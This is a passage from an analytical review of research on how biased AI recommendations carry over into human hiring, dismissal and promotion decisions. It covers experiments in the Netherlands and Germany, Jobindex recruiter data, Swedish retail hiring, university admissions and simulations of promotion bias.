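Nobody in the experiment received the same advice from a human, so the results can't show whether participants objected to algorithms in particular or trusted their own judgement over anyone else's. Participants also got no feedback on whether the AI was right, which some complained about in the interviews. The researchers built and tested their models on the same 528 applicants, which they acknowledge may overstate how well the models would do with new people. It was reasonable for an HR manager to doubt that income and age could predict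 how fast someone adds up.

### Which teacher to let go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands about a decision closer to promotion than to hiring. Participants acted as members of a school board that had taken on three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from consultants, and told everyone that it was 95% accurate.

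The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so the two always conflicted. In the second and third experiments, the researchers also varied the lowest-scoring teacher's surname. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", which is common among people with a Moroccan background. The table shows how many participants followed the score and let her go.

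| Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

(The comparison of names covers only participants of Dutch descent: 792 members of the public and 1,203 civil servants.)

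When choosing which teacher to let go, about four in five members of the public followed the written evaluation rather than the score. They were no more likely to follow a score from an algorithm than one from consultants, so the researchers found no automation bias. The score may have swayed hardly anyone. In the first two experiments, 11% of people let go the teacher the score put last, but about 8% let go the one teacher whom neither the score nor the evaluation had put last.

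In the second experiment, participants were more likely to let the low-scoring teacher go if she had a Moroccan name (47 of 383) than if she did not (35 of 409). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as evidence of selective adherence, but it rests on few people. The difference is statistically significant only with a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. It was no longer significant after the researchers removed people who had misread the task.

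Most of the difference also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. They let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go 12.9% of the time and the Dutch teacher 6.2%. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The contrast between the two sources could be due to chance, but the one-point difference in the algorithm group is very weak evidence that people follow an algorithm selectively.

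The design also does not separate ordinary discrimination from selective use of the advice, because only the teacher with the lowest score ever had a Moroccan name, and every participant saw a score. Some participants may have been quicker to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score. A version without scores, or one in which she scored well, would have separated the two.

The pattern reversed among civil servants. They were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than the Dutch one, and less likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from consultants. The timing of the survey probably matters, because the Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier, in January 2021, over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk when checking claims, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.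 A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between following the algorithm and following the consultants was small and not significant.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that participants may instead have given the answer they thought would look best, especially on a panel with links to the government. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations or show how long any new alertness lasted.

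### Correcting the scores of Turkish applicants

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) let people raise or lower an AI's scores for job candidates. The 260 German-speaking participants, most of whom had no experience in personnel work, assessed eight men for a management job and eight for a software job. Each man had a photo, a name, a brief career history and a score out of 100 that supposedly came from an algorithm. In each set of eight, two men with Turkish names were as qualified as two men with German names. Half of the participants saw nearly equal scores for these four men, and the other half saw scores about 10 points lower for the two with Turkish names.

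People who saw the biased scores made larger changes, 11.8 points on average compared with 9.5. Based on the published averages for each applicant, they raised the Turkish-named men's scores by 1.9 points and lowered the German-named men's by 4.0, which closed the gap by 5.9 points. But people who saw unbiased scores also shifted them by 1.6 points in favour of the Turkish-named men. The bias therefore prompted about 4 points of correction, and roughly 6 of the 10 points of bias remained. This is like a pass-through of 0.6, though the experiment had no unaided group, so the comparison is with people who saw unbiased scores.

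These participants could see the equally qualified men on the same page, which most recruiters can't. Even so, only 54 of the 130 people shown biased scores said, when asked, that the algorithm had favoured Germans. Of the 130 shown unbiased scores, 15 said the same. Allowing for such false alarms, perhaps a third of the people shown biased scores recognised the bias.

The paper's abstract links lower reliance on the algorithm to noticing the bias, but this holds for only one of its two measures of reliance. That measure was dissatisfaction with the algorithm's final choice of two men for each job, which in the biased version never included a Turkish-named man. Just over half of the dissatisfied people reported a bias, compared with about a quarter of the satisfied ones. The other measure was how much people changed the scores, and those who changed them more were no more likely to report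 a bias. They may have adjusted individual scores that looked wrong for a man's experience without seeing that the errors had a pattern.

The evidence that attitudes mattered is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with how much reviewers changed the algorithm's scores for each of two jobs. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. Reviewers with warmer feelings towards Turkish people made slightly larger changes for the management job. The researchers also added up changes regardless of direction, so a reviewer who lowered the Turkish-named men's scores even further would count as relying less on the biased algorithm.

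They also report that people with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias. But this analysis includes the 130 people who saw unbiased scores and had no bias to notice, so the result may partly reflect who tends to suspect discrimination when asked about it. The statistical model classified 73.5% of participants correctly, which is no better than guessing that nobody noticed any bias.

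### Resistance to fair advice

An AI that recommends candidates from a disadvantaged group doesn't always help them. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* reports a German experiment in which people without AI recommendations often chose candidates of another race. When the AI recommended such a candidate, people were less likely to choose that person. The researchers suggest this may be due to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow advice from algorithms.

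People may also prefer biased advice about themselves. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built two systems that suggested university subjects. One based its suggestions on the choices of people of the student's gender, and the researchers removed gender stereotypes from the other. On average, the more than 200 students in the study preferred the biased system, although the fairer one was just as accurate in tests. The researchers had also adjusted the fairer system to suggest popular subjects less often, so some students may have disliked its suggestions more for being unusual than for being fair.

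### Why the experiments disagree

The most obvious conflict between the studies is over how much people follow advice. Differences in how much other information participants had explain a good deal of it. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose among candidates who were about equally good, so they had little else to base their choice on. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that contradicted the score. The Commission's participants were in between, with six characteristics to weigh. They had also just stated their own preferences and seen them in a table, which may have encouraged them to stick to those preferences.

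Whether people are thinking about discrimination probably also affects which advice they follow. Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir (2026), in *Hiring in the Digital Society*, asked participants to choose between a male and a female candidate. They chose candidates recommended by an AI more often, but this effect was smaller when the recommendations were biased. Participants had answered questions about gender bias at the start, which may have made them wary of it or revealed what the researcher was looking for. They didn't rate the recommended candidates any higher, which suggests that the advice affected their choices without improving their opinion of the candidates.

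The Dutch civil servants may have been wary for a similar reason. The Commission's participants also received an explicit warning, yet they followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. But a national scandal is a much stronger warning than a paragraph of instructions, and the civil servants had no financial reason to follow a biased score.

Selective adherence is difficult to detect when few people follow the advice. Suppose the true figures were 12.3% and 8.6%, as in the second Dutch experiment. By the formula used earlier for gaps in selection rates, researchers would need about 1,070 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual two-sided test. They would need several times as many to test whether the difference is larger for algorithms than for human advisers. That experiment had about 400 in each group. Experiments of this size can easily miss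 real selective adherence, and they are likely to overestimate it when they find it.

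## Evidence from recruiters at work

In most of the experiments described so far, people had a few minutes to choose from a fixed set of candidates. A recruiter at work can also ignore the recommender or search for people it left out, and may have to deal with the consequences of the choice. Only a few studies have measured what happens to bias under these conditions, and their results don't all agree.

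### Nearly 59,000 vacancies in Denmark

The most detailed evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a client's vacancy, usually 15 to 25 per job. Since 2023, an AI system has chosen a list of 100 candidates for each vacancy, which recruiters see first when they open it. They can go through the list or skip it, then search by hand with keywords and filters.

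In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya of Jobindex and Toine Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters consulted the AI's list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695.

The study's parity ratio is the share of women with a CV online whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. It works like an impact ratio, except that women's rate is always the numerator, so it goes above 1 when women's rate is higher. Kaya and Bogers calculated it for each month and averaged the results. They did the same for people whose entries recruiters saw in a list ("viewed") and people whose details recruiters opened ("clicked").

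| Step | List skipped, manual search only | List consulted: people from the list | List consulted: people from later search | List consulted: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed | 0.687 | 0.650 | 0.754 | 0.734 |
| Clicked | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Contacted | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.876 | 0.854 |

To test what would happen if candidates were chosen by the AI's ranking alone, the researchers took as many people from the top of each list as the recruiter contacted. For vacancies where recruiters consulted the list, the ratio among these top candidates was 0.710. The AI's ranking therefore favoured men more than the recruiters' choices did, whether or not the recruiters consulted the list.

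With manual search as the baseline, pass-through for the people contacted from the list is (0.791 − 0.813) ÷ (0.710 − 0.813), or about 0.2. For the whole process it is (0.854 − 0.813) ÷ (0.710 − 0.813), or about −0.4. In other words, recruiters who consulted a list that favoured men ended up contacting a more balanced group than recruiters who skipped it. (The paper's text puts the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 at 0.063, which seems to belong to a different comparison. From the table, it is 0.041.)

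The list did so little damage partly because recruiters didn't use it much. The overall ratio of 0.854 is much closer to the ratio for later search than to the ratio for the list, which implies that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list.

Among the people they viewed on the AI's list, the recruiters were also about 22% more likely to contact a woman than a man (0.791 ÷ 0.650 = 1.22), compared with 18% in manual searches. Kaya and Bogers think that closer scrutiny makes the results fairer, and that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. But Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results, which would make it difficult to aim for diversity. Another possibility is that both the AI and the keyword search set a higher bar for women. A recruiter with good judgement would then partly correct for this, as described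 earlier, without knowing who was a woman.

### Did the list make recruiters fairer?

The most striking number in the table is the 0.876 for people whom recruiters found after consulting the list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations improved the searches that followed, but there is a more mundane explanation.

Suppose a database has equal numbers of men and women, and a recruiter searching by hand would contact 11 men and 9 women. If the AI's list includes 6 of those men and 4 of those women, the recruiter contacts them first, and the later search finds the remaining 5 men and 5 women. The later search has a ratio of 1, compared with 0.82 for the purely manual search, even though the recruiter has contacted the same 20 people. The ratio rises because the list included a larger share of the men, which left a larger share of the women for the later search. The fairer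 comparison is between the totals, 0.854 and 0.813.

Even that comparison was not randomized. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. If they tended to consult it for jobs that suit more of the women in the database, the ratio would be higher for those jobs even if the list had no effect.

The AI's results suggest that this happened. It produced a list for every vacancy, including those where the recruiter didn't consult it. Across all vacancies, the ratio among its top candidates was 0.699. Since the ratio was 0.710 where recruiters consulted the list, it must have been roughly 0.68 where they didn't. So the two sets of vacancies differed before the recruiters acted. In both sets, the recruiters' final ratio was about 1.2 times the AI's.

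Scaling up the unaided ratio to allow for this gives about 0.85 for the vacancies where recruiters consulted the list. Pass-through is then about 0.4 for the people contacted from the list and close to zero for the process as a whole. The correction is rough because it assumes that whatever made the AI pick more women for those jobs would have affected manual search equally. It still seems safer to conclude that the list did no visible harm overall than that it made recruiters fairer.

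The ratios in vacancies where recruiters consulted a list also rose over the 27 months. The researchers suggest this may be because recruiters learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio for the AI's own recommendations in those vacancies rose too, although Jobindex never retrained the system. Changes in the vacancies or the CV database could explain both increases.

None of these ratios adjusts for people's qualifications. The main analysis compares contacted people with everyone in the database, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated every electrician alike. A separate analysis compared people within 87 job categories, and recruiters still contacted men at a higher rate in 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's, but 1.39 for executive management. The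 mix of jobs therefore can't explain the whole gap, although people within a category as broad as childcare still have very different qualifications.

The data on gender are reasonably good. About 41% of the CVs included self-reported gender, and the researchers inferred gender from first names for another 36%, leaving 23% unknown. The trends were the same when they used only self-reported gender. A more serious limit is that the study measures whom recruiters contacted, which is an early step in hiring. Jobindex doesn't know whom its clients hired, and over 70% of the people its recruiters contacted never replied.

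### A fair list and a less fair result

*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional and algorithmic hiring at one of Sweden's largest food retailers while the company was moving from one to the other, using its employment records and job applications. The company wanted a more diverse staff, but algorithmic hiring reduced diversity. The main cause was how managers responded to the algorithm's results, not bias in the algorithm. Bursell and Roumbanis call this response *meta-algorithmic judgment*.

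Nordic Labour Journal's *AI in recruitment*, an interview with Moa Bursell, describes a hiring process in which applicants, mostly for checkout and warehouse jobs, answered questions about the job's requirements and took a personality test. Some also took a problem-solving test. An algorithm calculated how well each person met the requirements and gave managers a list of qualified candidates. People with non-European-sounding names did about as well on the tests as everyone else and appeared on the list in proportion to their share of applicants. Managers then rejected a disproportionate share of them when deciding whom to interview, but invited women in proportion to their share of the list.

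Surprisingly, managers had produced more diverse results when they ran the whole process themselves than when they received a fair list. Prejudice against certain names could explain why they discriminated despite the fair list, but if that were their only problem, the list shouldn't have made the outcome worse.

At Jobindex, a negative pass-through meant that the recruiters' results were more balanced than both their usual results and the AI's, but a negative value can also mean that results are less balanced than both. For example, with invented numbers, if the impact ratio for people with non-European names were 0.9 under traditional hiring, 1 on the algorithm's list and 0.7 after managers chose from the list, pass-through would be (0.7 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9), or −2.

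Bursell told Nordic Labour Journal that the data don't show why managers behaved this way. She suggests that managers may create diversity in their own way when they control the process, even if that way isn't the most meritocratic. For example, a manager might hire someone whom a reliable employee recommended, or who came into the shop to ask for work. An algorithm that supplies the candidates would remove those routes. Another guess is that managers feel freer to choose by "fit" when they receive a list of people already certified as qualified.

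The company didn't randomly assign vacancies to the two processes, so other changes during the transition could have contributed to the fall in diversity. The gap between the algorithm's list and the managers' choices is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on comparing the two processes.

### Random scores in university admissions

A randomised experiment would avoid these problems, but it would be unethical for an employer to give real applicants worse scores just to see what happens. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a study at a highly selective US university. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past admissions decisions. The models often disagreed about individuals but were about equally accurate overall, so no applicant got a score from a model known to be worse. For each of 19,545 applications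 in 2022, a random draw determined which model's score, from 1 to 10, the admissions officers saw.

The models gave 14,305 applicants different scores, which differed by about two points on average. Officers admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, and it didn't grow consistently when the two scores were further apart.

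Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw, but the margin of error allows for an effect of up to about one percentage point. With an admission rate of about 4%, an effect that large would give applicants with the more favorable score about a quarter more places. The experiment therefore shows that the officers didn't mostly copy the score, but they may still have relied on it a little.

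The experiment tested the effect of arbitrary differences in scores rather than discrimination, since the scores varied because of a modelling choice that was close to random for any one applicant. If both models underrated the same group, officers would have seen scores that were too low whichever model was used, and the experiment couldn't have detected the effect. The researchers also looked at demographic groups separately, including under-represented minorities and first-generation university students, and found no significant effect of the higher score in any of them. This makes it less likely that any one group's outcomes depended heavily on which score its members received.

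The result is still relevant to bias, because a biased score can only change an officer's mind if the officer pays attention to scores. But the researchers can't tell whether the officers gave the scores little weight or ignored only small differences between them. An officer who ignored only small differences would disregard a two-point error but might still act on a score of 1.

### What to compare an assisted process with

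Whether a recommender has made hiring less fair depends on what it is compared with. An employer considering dropping human review needs to know how the assisted process compares with the AI alone. At Jobindex, human review raised the ratio from 0.710 to 0.854. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% with staff involved and 20% with the algorithm alone.

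An employer considering buying a recommender needs to know what its recruiters do without one. At Jobindex, women were at a disadvantage when recruiters skipped the AI's list. Critics of biased software sometimes measure it only against perfect fairness, which is a reasonable goal, but unaided recruiters don't meet it either.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) makes the best case that AI assistance makes hiring fairer. The researchers advertised a real web developer job in the United States and paid 507 technology workers, most with hiring experience, to rate the applicants from 0 to 100. Each evaluator saw the interview answers and short profiles of two men and two women. The ratings helped decide who got an offer. Some evaluators saw first names, some saw no names, and some saw first names plus a score from a commercial AI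 tool.

| What evaluators saw | Average rating, men minus women |
|---|---|
| First names, no AI score | 2.9 points |
| No names, no AI score | 0.2 points |
| First names and AI score | 1.1 points |

Evaluators who worked without the AI tool scored men 2.9 points higher than women on average, and those who saw its scores rated men 1.1 points higher. Only the first gap is statistically significant. The tool itself scored women about two points higher than men, which could be chance. Pass-through is the change in the evaluators' gap divided by the difference between the AI's gap and their unaided gap, or (1.1 − 2.9) ÷ (−2 − 2.9), which is about 0.4. The AI also gave much lower scores overall, averaging 31 compared with 73 for unaided evaluators and 56 for those who saw its scores. Pass-through of the overall level is also about 0.4. The evaluators seem to have used the AI's scores without copying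 them, since only 8% of their ratings were within five points of the AI's.

The evidence that the AI scores narrowed the gap is weaker than it looks in the table. The change in the average gap, from 2.9 to 1.1, could easily be due to chance. The clearest change was among the highest ratings, which matter most for who gets a job. At the 90th percentile, the gap moved 6.6 points in women's favour.

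Evaluators who thought men were generally better at web development changed the most. Without AI scores they rated women 5.6 points lower than men, and with the scores the gap was 0.6 points. If evaluators adhered selectively, we would expect the reverse, since this group had the most reason to reject an AI that rated women as highly as men. Avery and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Some preference for men remained, as evaluators were more likely to go below the AI's score for women than for men.

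The same experiment shows that a recommender can change who applies. Before the ratings, the researchers randomly told applicants that either an AI or a hiring team would assess their interview answers. Mentioning AI raised the share of women who completed the application from 52% to 69% and lowered the share of men who did so from 60% to 48%. When the researchers combined this with the change in ratings, the estimated share of women around the 90th percentile of applicants rose from roughly 5% to 12%. An employer that looked only at how its recruiters treated the applications they received would miss part of this effect.

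These results came from a tool that showed no bias against women. Avery and colleagues estimate that the tool would have to be substantially biased before the assisted process produced less diversity than the unaided one. But they assume that evaluators would respond to a biased tool just as they did to this one, and they studied only one job.

AI scoring can help women reach a shortlist, but the format of the assessment can discourage them from completing it. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored recorded interviews for technology jobs. Compared with shortlists based on the recruiters' scores, those based on the AI's scores had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher and a share of people from under-represented racial minorities over 7 points higher. But the recorded interviews put off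 many applicants of both sexes, and women were 5 points less likely than men to complete them. The recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged applicants with the AI's help.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but smaller gap. About three quarters of applicants didn't complete an interview with an AI, and the dropout rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher for women than for men. In another experiment, 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs were interviewed by either a voice AI or a human recruiter, but humans made all the decisions. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, applicants reported half as much gender discrimination after an interview with the AI. This measures how fair the interview felt, so men and women could still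 have received offers at different rates.

### Why workplaces and laboratories differ

Pass-through was at least 0.67 in Wilson and colleagues' experiment on race but much lower at Jobindex, and the admissions officers responded little to the scores. Several differences between these settings could explain the varying results, but no study has varied them one at a time.

Time pressure may affect how much bias carries over from AI recommendations into recruiters' decisions. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes to choose three people from five CVs. Jobindex recruiters viewed an average of 106 entries per vacancy and opened about 24. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job during busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may be why the parity ratio varies so much from month to month. They didn't test this, but Jobindex probably has the records to do so.

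The chance to search further may matter even more. A laboratory participant who gets a biased set of ticks for five candidates must choose from those five. A Jobindex recruiter who finds six good people on the AI's list still needs another dozen or more, and looks for them with a different tool. This limits how much of the final result the AI can affect, even if the recruiter accepts its suggestions uncritically. At many employers that sort incoming applications, however, recruiters choose only from the applications they have.

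People at work may also have to answer for their choices. Jobindex recruiters can see how many of the people they contacted responded positively, and an admissions officer has to satisfy colleagues and an institution. But the Swedish managers would have had to work with the people they hired, and they still passed over candidates with non-European names. People who are accountable for finding good staff don't necessarily check whether they are being fair.

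Experience also has mixed effects. It gives recruiters reasons, good or bad, to disagree with the software. In *How Process Experts Enable and Constrain Fairness in AI-Driven Hiring*, Fernandez Cruz (2024) interviewed 42 recruiters who filled large numbers of jobs. They often departed from AI suggestions because of "cultural fit" or visual cues in an application, and defended this as expertise. Experience doesn't reliably prevent overreliance either. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using a high-quality AI, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

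Finally, Wilson and colleagues deliberately made each candidate's race visible, while Jobindex hid names and photos. Recruiters who can't see which group a candidate belongs to have little opportunity to add their own preference. This fits the web developer experiment, where the gap between men and women almost disappeared when evaluators saw no names. It also fits the Swedish case if managers there could see names, as their choices suggest. But hiding names from recruiters didn't make the AI's list at Jobindex any fairer. The women it left out could only get a call if a recruiter went looking for them.

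## Promotion and the build-up of bias over repeated decisions

An employer's software usually scores a job applicant once, but it may score an employee every year for a decade, and each score can affect the next promotion. A bias too small to notice in a single decision can add up over those years. It can also carry over from one decision to the next because managers adopt it or it enters the data used to train later software.

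### Where AI enters a promotion

Some software calculates a performance score from sales, call times or completed tasks. One such measure, used at Intuit, failed to recognize D.K.'s accent correctly, according to her complaint. A language model can draft a manager's written review from notes and earlier reviews. Other tools rate an employee's "potential", or how well they might do in a more senior job, or list the people who seem ready to move up. A manager or committee then decides whom to promote.

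One tool's output can become another's input. Suppose the bookkeeper gets the payroll job and redesigns the month-end checks in her first year. Her manager has AI draft her review, and the draft calls her "dependable" but leaves out the redesign. Next year's draft builds on this one, and another tool uses both to rate her potential. When a team leader's job comes up, all three documents describe her as dependable and omit the redesign, her best work.

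Surveys suggest that such uses are common. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports a 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers. Six in ten relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them, and 77% of those used it for promotions, or about 46% of all the managers. More than one in five frequently let AI make final decisions without human input. ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI To Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US managers at larger companies, all of whom used AI at work. Two in five had let AI make a layoff decision with no human review.

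These numbers call for some caution. Both surveys come from commercial websites, and a manager who "uses AI for promotions" may have let it choose the candidate or only asked it to edit a paragraph. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025) introduces the Resume Builder results with "If a recent survey is to be believed". TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* reports that a third of managers use AI for feedback, a lower figure for a narrower use.

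There is much less direct evidence on bias. No published experiment seems to have given managers biased AI ratings of their own staff and recorded whom they promoted. The closest is probably the Dutch work on which teacher to let go, but those participants had never met the teachers. *Source matters, AI anxiety less so* tested how employees react to performance feedback from a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. The source affected eight of the nine reactions measured, including motivation and the relationship with the supervisor, but the experiment wasn't about bias. The pass-through values from hiring experiments can't simply be applied to promotion, because managers know much more about the people they are judging.

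### What a manager already knows

A recruiter who sees a low AI score has only a CV to compare it with, whereas a manager may have worked with the employee for years and know that her sales fell because she was training two new colleagues. If people mainly use AI advice when they have little other information, as the hiring experiments suggest, managers will probably follow it less than recruiters do.

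But much of the software's information may come from the same manager. Suppose the bookkeeper's work deserves 75 out of 100, and her manager, who thinks older staff are slow to learn, has given her 70 three years running. The software averages those ratings and also gives her 70. The manager sees that the score matches his own and becomes more confident in his view, although the score is based only on his earlier ratings. A wrong score from an independent source would at least have given him a reason to look again.

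Software that reproduces managers' ratings could do harm by making the managers surer of a biased judgement that they might otherwise have revised. Pass-through can't measure this effect, because the software gives nearly the same results as the managers do unaided.

Employers have fewer ways to protect against bias in promotion than in hiring. Hiding names doesn't help when a manager is choosing among eight members of their own team. A manager who promotes one person every year or two also makes far too few decisions for a pattern of bias to show.

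### Four rounds of promotion

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women start in junior jobs at an employer. In each round, the employer promotes 30% of the remaining men and 27% of the remaining women, an impact ratio of 0.9.

| After | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate so far | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | – | 50% |
| Round 1 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Round 2 | 900 | 729 | 0.81 | 45% |
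| Round 3 | 270 | 197 | 0.73 | 42% |
| Round 4 | 81 | 53 | 0.66 | 40% |

The ratios multiply as they do across the stages of hiring, so the four rounds together give 0.9⁴, or 0.66, although each round passes the four-fifths rule. If managers without AI would promote men and women at equal rates and the AI's list had a ratio of 0.8, a pass-through of 0.5 would produce the 0.9 in each round, so the AI wouldn't have to dominate anyone's decisions.

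The example assumes that nobody leaves, that the employer fills no senior jobs from outside, and that people who miss a promotion never get another chance. The last assumption matters most. Suppose everyone can try again each year, with the same 30% chance for men and 27% chance for women at every level. Men then take an average of 13.3 years to gain four promotions, and women take 14.8. After ten years, 35% of the men and 27% of the women have all four, so the women's rate is 0.78 times the men's. Some women who would have been shut out are now promoted later, but the delay still costs them pay and may leave some without enough working years to reach the top.

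The ratio also may not stay at 0.9. As with hiring shortlists, a good manager in a later round can partly make up for a higher bar in an earlier one, but repeating the same deduction as standards rise makes the ratio worse. The actual figure could therefore be higher or lower than 0.66.

Fixing the recommender later doesn't undo the imbalance it has already created. If the bias in the example stopped after the second round, 81 men and 66 women would reach the top, and the ratio would stay at 0.81. HR Exchange Network's *Equal Opportunity Or Affirmative Action?* describes a simulated company where removing even a small gender bias in promotions didn't eliminate the imbalance it had created over five years.

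### Simulations of a whole company

The classic study of this effect is *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation* by Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996). They simulated an organisation with several levels, in which women received slightly lower performance ratings than men on average, and repeatedly filled vacancies by promoting highly rated people. The small difference in ratings grew into a large gap between the numbers of men and women who reached the top.

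This line of research measures bias as the share of the variation in ratings that sex accounts for. With equally large groups, a "small" bias of 1% is a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation between men's and women's average ratings, and a 5% bias is nearly half of one. If ratings follow a bell curve and the top 10% of men win promotion, a 1% bias means that only about 6.9% of women do. That is an impact ratio of 0.69, which fails the four-fifths rule in a single round.

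Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the simulation and found that the male advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to build up. It also required a constant gap in average ratings, an equal spread of ratings among men and women, and a low rate of departures unrelated to performance. The effect of bias shrank when departures were more frequent or more closely related to good or poor performance.

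Meldgin and colleagues also found that differences in the spread of ratings can often matter more than differences in the average. Suppose promotion requires a rating two standard deviations above the men's mean, which 2.3% of men achieve. If women's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower, 1.8% of them reach it. If women have the same average as men but a 10% narrower spread, only 1.3% do, and an employer that compared only average ratings would find no difference. An AI could plausibly narrow the spread, because a model with little information about a group tends to rate its members closer to the average, which helps the weakest and hurts the strongest.

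Researchers who simulated a company conclude that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes against rating bias. That may be true in their simulation, but it depends on recognising high performers correctly, which a biased rating tool would do badly.

*Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007), co-written by two of the original researchers, extended the simulation to other causes of inequality. It modelled companies with 757, 3,578 and 27,531 managers. Even without any bias in ratings, dividing careers into line jobs, which run the main business, and staff jobs, which support it, cut women's share of chief executives to between 25% and 30%. Adding a 5% bias lowered that share to 10% in the smallest company and 5% in the largest. Women generally did better in smaller companies, where there are fewer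 competitions between the bottom and the top. An employer's promotion figures can therefore be unequal for reasons unrelated to its AI, and a biased AI can make existing inequality considerably worse.

How fast the effects appear depends on the simulation. Fortune's *A simulated workplace shows how sexist slights can cripple a woman's career* (2021) describes one by the writer Jessica Nordell, in which undervaluing a woman's performance by 3% meant she took 8.5 years to rise from entry level to executive, while a man took four. A 3% deduction can have this large an effect when many competitors have nearly equal scores, because a small loss then moves someone down many places. None of these simulations included an AI recommender. They show what repeated bias could do, but not how much bias real managers adopt from software.

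### Bias that stays with the manager

A manager who has worked with a biased tool may keep some of its bias after the employer switches it off. The best-known test of this, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), used a medical task unrelated to employment. Participants looked at pictures of dark and light tissue cells and diagnosed an invented disease with a simple rule, such as "more dark cells than light ones means the patient has it". Some also saw a label from a simulated AI. The label was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which had 40% dark cells.

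In an experiment with 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two online experiments then tested what happened when the AI was removed. Vicente and Matute (2026) later replicated the effect with the same kind of task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. The table shows error rates on the type of sample the AI got wrong. For the 2026 experiment, the assisted group is the one that received no warning about AI errors.

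| Experiment | With AI | Same people after AI was removed | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 participants | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 participants | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, 243 participants | 35% | 24% | 6% |

Depending on the experiment, between about 45% and 87% of the extra errors remained after the AI was removed. Results varied a lot between individuals, so the averages probably reflect a minority who often copied the AI's mistake and a larger number who rarely did.

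Practice without the AI didn't protect people. In the 2023 experiment with 197 participants, half did 40 samples alone before getting the AI's help, and their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37%. Noticing the AI's mistakes wasn't enough either, since 81% of all participants said they had noticed some.

The bias may carry over because people stopped looking carefully while they had the AI's help and needed time to start again, or because they learned the AI's rule. Inattention would presumably fade quickly, while a learned rule could last. The 2023 experiments included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of five of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.2 among people who had never used it. This suggests that they learned something, because inattention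 alone shouldn't favour one answer.

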